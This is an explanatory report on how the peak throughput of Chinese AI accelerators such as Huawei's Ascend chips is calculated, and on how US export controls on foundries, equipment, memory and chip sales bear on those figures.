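# Peak Compute Performance of Chinese AI Accelerators under Export Controls

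## What peak throughput measures and how a chip produces it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Its designers rate it by peak throughput, the most operations per second it could perform if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. They usually quote this in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or PFLOPS (thousands of trillions). Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China, and its officials use peak throughput to decide which chips count as advanced. Chinese companies, led by the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, design their own accelerators and publish a peak for each generation. Those figures are useful evidence of what China's chip industry can do under the controls, as long as the reader knows what determines them.

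### The parts of an accelerator

To multiply two matrices, a chip must multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total a vast number of times. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations on datasheets. An accelerator gets its speed from thousands of circuits that do little besides multiply-accumulates.

Designers group these circuits into cores. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) describes three kinds of arithmetic unit in a core of Huawei's Ascend chips. The matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, multiplies one 16-by-16 block of numbers by another in each clock cycle. Each of the 256 entries in the result needs 16 multiply-accumulates, so the cube performs 4,096 multiply-accumulates, or 8,192 operations, per cycle. Vector units handle calculations on lists of numbers, such as trigonometric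 functions, and a scalar unit handles single numbers and the flow of the program. According to *Ascend to Science* (2026), the Ascend 910 family has two vector units for each cube; they are more flexible than the cube but have a lower peak. The headline figure for an accelerator is therefore mostly, and often entirely, the output of its matrix units. Nvidia, the American market leader, uses a similar arrangement, and each core of its H100 chip contains four matrix units, which it calls tensor cores.

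The cores sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 mm². *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) attributes that limit to the mask used to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. To fit more arithmetic units than one die can hold, designers place several dies side by side in a package, the finished component. Most packages also hold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies connected to the logic by thousands of fine wires in a base layer called the interposer. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), for instance, Huawei's 2024 flagship has two identical dies, each with 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, which share eight memory stacks.

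Memory speed does not affect a chip's peak throughput, but it strongly affects how close the chip comes to that peak. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) divides the first Ascend 910's peak of 256 TFLOPS by its memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second to get about 213 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations than that on each byte it fetches leaves arithmetic units idle. For the H100, the same division gives about 295.

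### The peak formula

Four numbers determine the peak of a chip:

**peak throughput = operations per cycle per core × cores per die × clock speed × dies per package**

In a hypothetical chip, each core has 1,000 multiply-accumulate circuits. Each circuit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the core performs 2,000 operations per cycle. A die with 50 cores performs 100,000. At 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second, the die reaches 100 trillion operations per second, or 100 TFLOPS. A package with two dies reaches 200 TFLOPS.

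Because the terms multiply, anyone who knows them can work out how much each one contributed to a change in the peak. Suppose the successor to the invented chip has only 40 cores per die but runs at 1.2 GHz. The higher clock speed multiplies the peak by 1.2 and the lower core count multiplies it by 0.8, so the peak falls only slightly, from 200 to 192 TFLOPS, even though both changes are large.

The same method can be used in reverse to calculate a term that a company has not stated. Nvidia sells two versions of the H100 that use the same die design. The full die has 144 cores, of which 132 are active in the faster version and 114 in the slower one. Switching off some cores lets a company sell dies that have a defective core. Nvidia's launch whitepaper gave preliminary, rounded FP16 peaks of 1,000 TFLOPS for the faster version and 800 for the slower one. The slower version therefore has 80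 percent of the faster one's peak, but 86 percent of its active cores. Since the other terms are the same, its clock must be about 7 percent slower.

The formula also works for a Chinese chip, the Ascend 910. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, lists the chip as having 32 cores, 4,096 circuits per core and a 1.0 GHz clock. With these figures, the formula gives 262 TFLOPS, within 3 percent of the published 256.

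### Number formats

The number of operations per cycle depends on how many bits each number uses. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. FP16 has 16 bits, 10 of them for the mantissa. The H100 supports two versions of FP8. One has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and the other has 5 and 2, which gives it a wider range but less precision. FP4 uses 4 bits in total. INT8, an older 8-bit format, stores whole numbers and has no exponent.

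A multiplier for short numbers takes less silicon because it has to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. An FP16 mantissa has 11 binary digits, including an implicit leading 1, so multiplying two of them requires 121 digit products. The more precise version of FP8 has a 4-digit mantissa and requires 16. Adders, exponent logic and wiring shrink less, but a designer can usually fit at least two 8-bit multipliers into the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Two 8-bit numbers also fit on the wires that carry one 16-bit number.

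Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput. The H100's throughput exactly doubles from FP16 to FP8. Each circuit in the Ascend 910 performs either one FP16 or two INT8 multiply-accumulates per cycle. A designer who devotes extra silicon to the shorter format can get more than a doubling.

A chip benefits from a number format only if it has circuits for that format. Huawei's dual-die Ascend 910 lacks native FP8, so it does its 8-bit work in INT8. Emulating a higher-precision format lowers throughput. The first Ascend 910 has no matrix circuits for 32-bit numbers, so *SGEMM-cube* approximates each 32-bit matrix multiplication with three in FP16, which cuts the effective peak from 256 TFLOPS to about 85.

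Shorter number formats are less precise. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A series of peaks that switches to shorter formats along the way therefore overstates how fast the hardware improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise this objection to "Huang's law", a well-known account of Nvidia's progress that starts in FP16 and ends in FP4. Its growth rate is nearly double the one they find.

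### Dense and sparse figures

Some vendors also publish a higher peak, the sparse figure, which assumes that many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's matrix units can skip multiplications by zero if every group of four consecutive values contains at least two zeros. The chip then processes the same matrix in half the time, and the vendor counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. The dense figure counts only the operations the chip performs.

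Nvidia's current H100 page lists 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8, marked with an asterisk as a sparse figure. The dense peak is half that, 1,979 TFLOPS. Comparing the sparse figure with a Chinese chip's dense peak makes the H100's peak look twice as high relative to the Chinese chip's as it is. All figures from here on are dense.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A peak means little without its number format, and a law that set a limit in TFLOPS alone would have to name a format too. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, got around this by multiplying the format back in. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

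**TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation**

The 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet peak times the number of bits. In the Bureau's example, a chip with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one with 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800, which is one of the legal thresholds. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in bit length, the longer one counts. TPP covers all processing units on the chip and uses dense figures, the format that gives the highest result, and the highest peak the manufacturer claims.

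Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. All the advanced processes relevant here use such transistors. The area includes parts of a logic die that do no arithmetic and cores that the maker has switched off, but excludes memory stacks.

The H100's dense FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOPS, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. FP16 gives the same TPP because the peak is half as high and the format is twice as long. The die measures 814 mm², so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Density is more informative than TPP about manufacturing, because a company can raise TPP just by using more silicon, while raising density takes a better process, a better design or a faster clock.

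Analysts often express the combined computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of shipments, divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Epoch AI's study of Huawei uses TPP instead. The two methods usually give similar results, because a chip's peak usually doubles when the bit length halves. Huawei's Ascend 950 of 2026, at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, equals about 0.51 of an H100 by either method. Both methods compare only rated peaks and leave out memory, networking and software.

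### Designers and factories

Nine Chinese designers publish figures relevant to the comparison. Huawei, the largest, develops its Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Cambricon, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, specialises in accelerators. The search company Baidu designs the Kunlun series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has a chip arm called T-Head. Hygon makes server processors as well as accelerators. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads, whose graphics processors also run AI models. Veterans of the American chip company AMD founded MetaX in Shanghai in 2020. Biren, founded in Shanghai in 2019, designs processors for data centres. The internet group Tencent is a major backer of Enflame, another Shanghai company.

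A chip designer produces files that describe the chip's physical layout. As IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, a factory then builds the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 mm across. Companies that do this for outside designers are called foundries. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. SMIC is China's leading foundry, but export controls keep it from obtaining the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei has relied heavily on foreign supplies of HBM, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding its HBM production.

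### Where published figures come from

Many peak throughput figures first appear in keynotes. Huawei presented its chip roadmap in a keynote at a 2026 engineering conference, and a keynote is often the only source for chips that do not yet exist. Keynote figures are round numbers from companies promoting their own products, and they may come without the core count or clock speed needed to check them.

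Developer documents are better sources because programmers need accurate details of the hardware. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, based its study of the Ascend 910B on technical documents for two generations of the chip and for more than 20 server products. It concluded that hardware accounted for only 75 percent of the advertised increase in peak performance, according to TechRadar's *Huawei claimed that its AI chip is faster than Nvidia's A100*. Technical papers can still disagree with CSET's findings. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) lists the 910B at 256 TFLOPS in FP16, the same as its predecessor, although CSET found a higher maximum for the newer chip. This may be partly because a single name can cover several products with different numbers of active cores. Huawei sold the first Ascend 910 in five models.

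Securities law penalises false statements in the prospectuses that companies publish when they list their shares, so these documents are fairly reliable on products, sales and suppliers. However, they are written for investors and may give a peak throughput figure without the details behind it.

Of these sources, only teardowns do not depend on the designer's account. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes die photographs that show a compute die, an input-output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies in the Ascend 910, and fewer cores on the 910B. Photographs can establish a die's area and number of cores, but not its clock speed or which cores the maker has switched off, so even a good teardown has to be combined with a document to complete the formula.

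Few independent performance tests exist. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, rated chips once from their datasheets and once with an empirical calibration, and the two ratings differed by about 31 percent for both the Ascend 910B and MetaX's C500. The gap was 74 percent for AMD's MI300X, so the problem is not limited to Chinese chips. Their rating mixes arithmetic with other properties, though, and they are promoting their own metering unit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters of American chips to China who want case-by-case review of a licence must now have an independent US laboratory confirm specifications that include TPP. The requirement does not cover chips that Chinese companies design and sell at home. For those chips, the most trustworthy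 peak figure is one that matches the formula's result when the core count and clock speed come from separate sources.

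## The export controls that bear on chip performance

US export controls affect the peak throughput of Chinese accelerators through four channels: access to foreign foundries, purchases of chipmaking equipment, supplies of high-bandwidth memory, and sales of foreign chips in China. Foundry and equipment controls act directly on the peak formula, because the manufacturing process determines how many cores fit on a die and how fast they can run. Memory controls and sales policy work less directly. The main steps were:

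| Date | Measure | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US puts Huawei on the Entity List | Foundries |
| 2019 | Netherlands withholds a licence to ship an EUV machine to China | Equipment |
| May 2020 | US extends its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei | Foundries |
| December 2020 | US puts SMIC on the Entity List | Equipment |
| October 2022 | First performance thresholds for chips; limits on tools for advanced Chinese factories | Foundries, equipment, sales |
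| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more chipmaking tools | Equipment |
| October 2023 | Thresholds based on TPP and performance density | Foundries, sales |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and further tools | Memory, equipment |
| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips | Foundries |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 needs a licence | Sales |
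| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 | Sales |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access; stricter foundry presumption | Foundries, sales |

### Access to foreign foundries

Suppliers need a licence to provide goods covered by US export law to organisations on the Entity List. When the Commerce Department added Huawei to the list in May 2019, the law did not cover chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs, as long as the chips had little American content. TSMC therefore kept making the Ascend 910, a 7 nm chip that Huawei launched that August.

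A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also applies if the plant that made the item, or a major component of it, is such a product. Every advanced foundry uses American tools, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments in September 2020. Huawei had to move its designs to SMIC, whose processes were less advanced.

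In October 2022 the Bureau added limits that apply to any advanced chip bound for China, whoever designed it. The rule in the Federal Register (2022) required a licence for any chip that had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The foreign direct product rule extended these limits to foundries abroad, so a Chinese designer could no longer have TSMC make a chip that Nvidia could not sell in China.

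#### Biren's BR100

The most powerful Chinese design affected by the 2022 limits was Biren's BR100, unveiled that August. It had two compute dies with 77 billion transistors on 1,074 mm² of silicon, 64 gigabytes of HBM, and a 550-watt power rating. TSMC was to make it on a 7 nm process. Biren gave its peak as 1,024 TFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16, and 2,048 trillion operations per second in INT8. Either figure gives a TPP of 16,384, slightly above the H100's 15,832 and more than three times the threshold.

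Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production for Biren while it worked out whether the new rule applied. The following month the Financial Times reported that Biren and Alibaba were modifying designs to stay within the limits. Biren changed the BR100's transfer rate on its website from 640 gigabytes per second to 576.

The 10 percent cut in link speed put the chip below the 600 GB/s limit without reducing its peak performance. To get under the performance limit instead, Biren would have had to cut that peak by more than 70 percent. Slower links matter most when many chips train one model together, so the rule made the BR100 somewhat worse for large clusters.

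#### The 2023 thresholds

Nvidia had used the same loophole for its China models, and the Bureau closed it in October 2023. According to CSET, the new rule dropped the transfer rate and based controls on total performance, performance density and whether the seller designs or markets the chip for data centres. The rule, published in the Federal Register, created an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. Export Compliance Daily also lists the limits for these tiers. Exporters can ship some lower-tier chips after notifying the Bureau, without a full licence application.

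| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Equivalent FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | 300 TFLOPS or more |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 100 TFLOPS or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 150 to under 300 TFLOPS |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 100 TFLOPS or more |

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* why the Bureau added density limits. With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could combine many small chips, each below the limit, to match the performance of one restricted chip. Small dies made on an advanced process have a high density even when their TPP is modest, so the density limits cover them.

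A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs at least 811 mm² of logic silicon to keep its density below 5.92. That area is close to the largest die a factory can make, and the chip still falls in the lower tier. To avoid both tiers with a single data-centre die, a designer has to keep the TPP below 2,400, or 150 TFLOPS in FP16, and needs about 750 mm² of silicon to get near that limit. The density limits do not apply below a TPP of 1,600.

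#### MetaX and Enflame

After October 2023, slowing a chip's interconnect no longer helped it avoid the controls, so a Chinese designer that wanted to keep using TSMC had to reduce the chip's computing performance. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the rules. MetaX's less powerful chip was the C280. The company's most advanced product, the C500, had sold out in China earlier in 2024.

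The BR100 had a performance density of about 15.3. A designer using the same process and a similar layout would have had to cut performance per square millimetre by about 61 percent to get below 5.92, and by 79 percent to get below 3.2. The peaks of Chinese chips made by TSMC after 2023 are therefore poor evidence of what their designers could do. Biren could no longer have even a reduced design made at TSMC, because the Bureau put it and Moore Threads on the Entity List in the same month.

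#### The Sophgo breach and the transistor count

The thresholds worked only if foundries knew what they were making. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. By outside estimates, more than two million such dies reached Huawei. The 910B and its dual-die successor are therefore reliable evidence of SMIC's abilities only if one knows which foundry made a particular die.

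In November 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. That month it also changed what foundries must check. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) gives the reasons. A designer can misstate a chip's performance, a contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. A customer can also order dies that look harmless on their own and have another company combine them in a more powerful package.

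The Bureau therefore turned to two properties that are easier to verify: the process node, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry can confirm with the packaging company. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. The 2025 rule gave it three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, initially 33 of them, or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer.
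- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same count.

Companies headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorized designers, so the transistor limit was the one that mattered to them. Before 2025, foundries had only a warning sign, which applied to chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds, and the BR100's figures support this finding. A chip with the BR100's TPP per transistor would reach a TPP of about 10,600 with 50 billion transistors and about 6,400 with 30 billion, so the transistor limit does not replace the limit on TPP.

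In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the presumption again by reducing the ways to overcome it for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean trade-press report, 이 (2026) explains that designers with a base or an ultimate parent in China can no longer use either transistor-count route. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through Southeast Asian subsidiaries. Designers in those five countries can still apply for approval. For Chinese designers, the two rules together appear to leave a licence as the only option, even for chips far below the performance thresholds.

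### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese chip designers who cannot use TSMC depend on SMIC and other domestic foundries, which depend on foreign machines. The most important of these machines is the lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC ordered one, but the Dutch government withheld the export licence in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

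Chinese foundries therefore use deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. Export law compares scanners by the smallest feature they can resolve:

**minimum resolvable feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula gives about 36 nm for these machines and about 10 nm for a standard EUV machine, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33. For DUV machines without water, which have an aperture of about 0.93, it gives 52 nm. The legal limit for DUV tools is 45 nm, so it in effect separates the machines without water from the immersion machines.

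A foundry can print finer features with a DUV scanner by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a method called multipatterning. Each exposure has to line up with the last, so alignment accuracy, or overlay, matters as much as resolution. The control list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule distinguishes immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better from those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

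Governments tightened the limits on Chinese chipmaking in steps. In December 2020 the US put SMIC on the Entity List, with a policy of refusing licences for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nm and below. The October 2022 rule restricted American tools and staff at any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. Japan and the Netherlands added controls in 2023, and the Netherlands required licences for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion scanners. In October 2023 the US extended its controls to scanners with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm bound for advanced Chinese factories.

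By the end of 2024, the controls covered much more than scanners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list includes equipment for wafer etching, deposition, heating, cleaning and inspection. It also includes upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1 percent, and design software for multipatterning. Software for designing a package and its dies together is also listed, which is relevant to the number of dies per package in the peak formula.

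Equipment limits reduce peak performance mainly by restricting how densely a foundry can pack transistors, and therefore how many cores fit on a die of a given size. Multipatterning can make up part of the difference, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect. With more defects, the designer has to switch off more cores or choose a smaller die. The controls have made advanced production harder but have not prevented it, since SMIC still produces 7 nm-class chips with its existing DUV machines.

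### High-bandwidth memory

Until the end of 2024, Chinese designers could buy HBM from abroad, chiefly from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, issued on December 2, 2024, extended export controls to HBM, including stacks made outside the US. The controls cover stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production.

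A designer that can't get fast memory can still publish a high peak, but the chip will reach it less often. If Huawei had doubled the first Ascend 910's peak and kept the same memory, programs would have needed about 427 operations per byte of memory traffic, instead of 213, to keep the arithmetic units busy. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore makes extra arithmetic capacity less useful. It also limits how many finished packages a company can assemble, even when it has enough logic dies.

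Huawei and other buyers stockpiled HBM before the ban, and some HBM continued to reach China afterwards. The controls treat a package that combines memory with a processor as a processor if processing is its main function. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that intermediaries had exploited this rule by shipping HBM in packages with a simple logic die, so that buyers in China could recover the memory. Huawei has also begun to use its own memory, and CXMT's expansion may eventually make foreign supply less important.

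### Sales of foreign chips in China

Nvidia's sales in China reduce the demand for domestic chips, and so the money their designers have for the next generation, but they do not directly change a Chinese chip's peak performance. The chips that Nvidia made for China also show how closely a designer can tailor a chip to the export-control thresholds.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which kept the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule blocked exports of both to China. Their replacement, the H20, uses the same die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic units disabled. Its dense FP16 peak of 148 TFLOPS gives a TPP of 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9, both just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia kept the fast memory because the thresholds did not cover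 it, so the H20 was much better at generating text from a trained model than its peak suggests.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, citing its memory and interconnect bandwidth. It reversed course in July and agreed in August to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were impeding sales by questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the American think tank IFP, the regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, by December 2025.

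#### The H200

President Trump announced that month that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's die and better memory. This was a far larger concession than allowing the H20, since the H200's TPP is 15,832, or 6.7 times as high. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule also limited shipments to China to half the volume sold in the US. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Their calculation counts the H200 as uncontrolled, although it still needed a licence.

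Americans disagreed about how chip sales to China would affect Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that leaving the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. IFP argued that sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its chipmakers, because domestic factories could not meet demand and Beijing would reserve part of the market for them regardless. Beijing's actions in 2026 support IFP's prediction that it would reserve part of the market.

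Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Kessler said a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). He had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American reluctance does not seem to have been the cause.

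In August, China approved the first H200 deliveries to Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing thus let its largest internet companies use the H200 while keeping most of the chips out of the market that Huawei and its rivals serve.

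Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, 2026, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that the company was no longer shipping them. The decision came days after Huang stepped down, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). It ended an arrangement that routed the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The January rule still allows licences, so the halt is Nvidia's decision and a later management could reverse it.

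#### Chips outside China

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips in other countries. On May 31, 2026 the Bureau issued guidance on exports to the overseas units of Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that such exports have required a licence since November 2023, wherever the unit is. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, however, the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully train a model in a foreign data centre on rented chips that it could not have imported.

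Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the combined rating of about 758 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit applies jointly to data centres that work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites. Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

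## Huawei's chips from the Ascend 910 to the 910C

Huawei released three generations of data-centre AI chips between 2019 and 2025: the Ascend 910, 910B and 910C. In all three, the matrix unit in each core performs 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle. Their peak performance figures differ because Huawei changed the number of cores, the clock speed and the number of dies, and began including the vector units in the total. The specifications below come mainly from CSET, *Ascend to Science* and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

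| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold or documented | 2019 | 2022 | 2024–2025 |
| Compute dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Active cores per die | 30–32 | 20–25 | 24 or 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Published FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | 256–320 | 280–400 | up to 800 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32–64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 0.8–1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |

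The names are easy to confuse because the 910 B, with a space, is a first-generation chip, while the 910B, without one, is the second generation. The first generation has five models, including the 910 A, 910 B and 910 B Pro. CSET found at least four models of the second, the 910B1 to the 910B4. One server specification from March 2022 lists the 910 A, 910 B and 910 B Pro as options, all of them first-generation chips that TSMC made. *Multi-Scale Dequant* gives 256 TFLOPS for the 910B, but that figure may belong to a first-generation chip.

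Huawei's engineers call the 910C the "Ascend 910" in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. A peak performance figure for the "Ascend 910" can therefore refer to either the original 910 or the 910C, which is about three times as fast.

Peak performance also varies within a generation. A datasheet from Huawei (2021) gives 2.56 PFLOPS for a server with eight first-generation chips, or 320 TFLOPS each. Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) lists a training card with a chip of the same generation at 280 TFLOPS, and technical papers usually use 256. The fastest model is 25 percent above the slowest, a gap as large as the advertised improvement from the best 910 to the best 910B.

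### CSET's comparison of the 910 and 910B

In CSET's comparison, the fastest 910 model reached 320 TFLOPS in FP16 and the fastest 910B reached 400. CSET attributed half of the increase to a higher clock speed, a quarter to the second vector unit in each core, and a quarter to a change in how Huawei calculates the peak.

Huawei counted only matrix-unit operations in the first generation's peak but added vector-unit operations for the second. Huawei may have had a technical reason, since the documents CSET read indicate that machine-learning programs could not use the vector units directly until the second generation. But the change makes the two published peaks hard to compare. CSET estimated that the first chip would have reached 340 TFLOPS under the new method, which would make the hardware improvement 60 TFLOPS rather than the 80 that the published peaks imply.

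The shares for the vector unit and the counting change do not reproduce. CSET calculates the peak of a 910B as follows:

**peak in TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000**

The matrix unit performs 8,192 of the 8,704 operations per core per cycle, which leaves 512 for the two vector units, or 256 each. *Ascend to Science* supports this number. It gives the width of a vector unit as 2,048 bits, enough for 128 FP16 numbers, and a multiplication and an addition on each makes 256 operations. The vector units therefore supply about 6 percent (512 ÷ 8,704) of the 910B's peak, or 24 of its 400 TFLOPS, whereas CSET's two shares for vector units add up to 40 TFLOPS.

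The mistake probably lies in the figure of 340 TFLOPS for the first chip. Multiplying 320 by 8,704 ÷ 8,192 gives exactly 340, so CSET seems to have credited each core of the older chip with two vector units, although its own description gives it one. With one unit per core, the total is 330. The split then changes:

| Cause of the rise from 320 to 400 TFLOPS | CSET | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher clock speed, less the effect of fewer cores | 40 | 58 |
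| Second vector unit | 20 | 12 |
| Counting the vector units | 20 | 10 |

The change in counting may account for less than 10 TFLOPS. *Ascend to Science* lists 2 TFLOPS of 32-bit vector arithmetic for the first chip's 32 vector units. At 1 GHz, that is about 64 operations per unit per cycle, half the rate of the newer units. If the old units also run at half the newer units' rate in FP16, counting them adds only 5 TFLOPS.

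Hardware thus accounts for 70 to 75 of the 80 TFLOPS, or roughly 90 percent of the advertised rise, compared with CSET's figure of 75 percent, so Huawei inflated the comparison less than CSET thought. The correction is small in absolute terms. The best 910B is 21 to 23 percent faster than the best 910 on a consistent count and 18 percent faster on CSET's figures, a modest gain for three years' work in either case.

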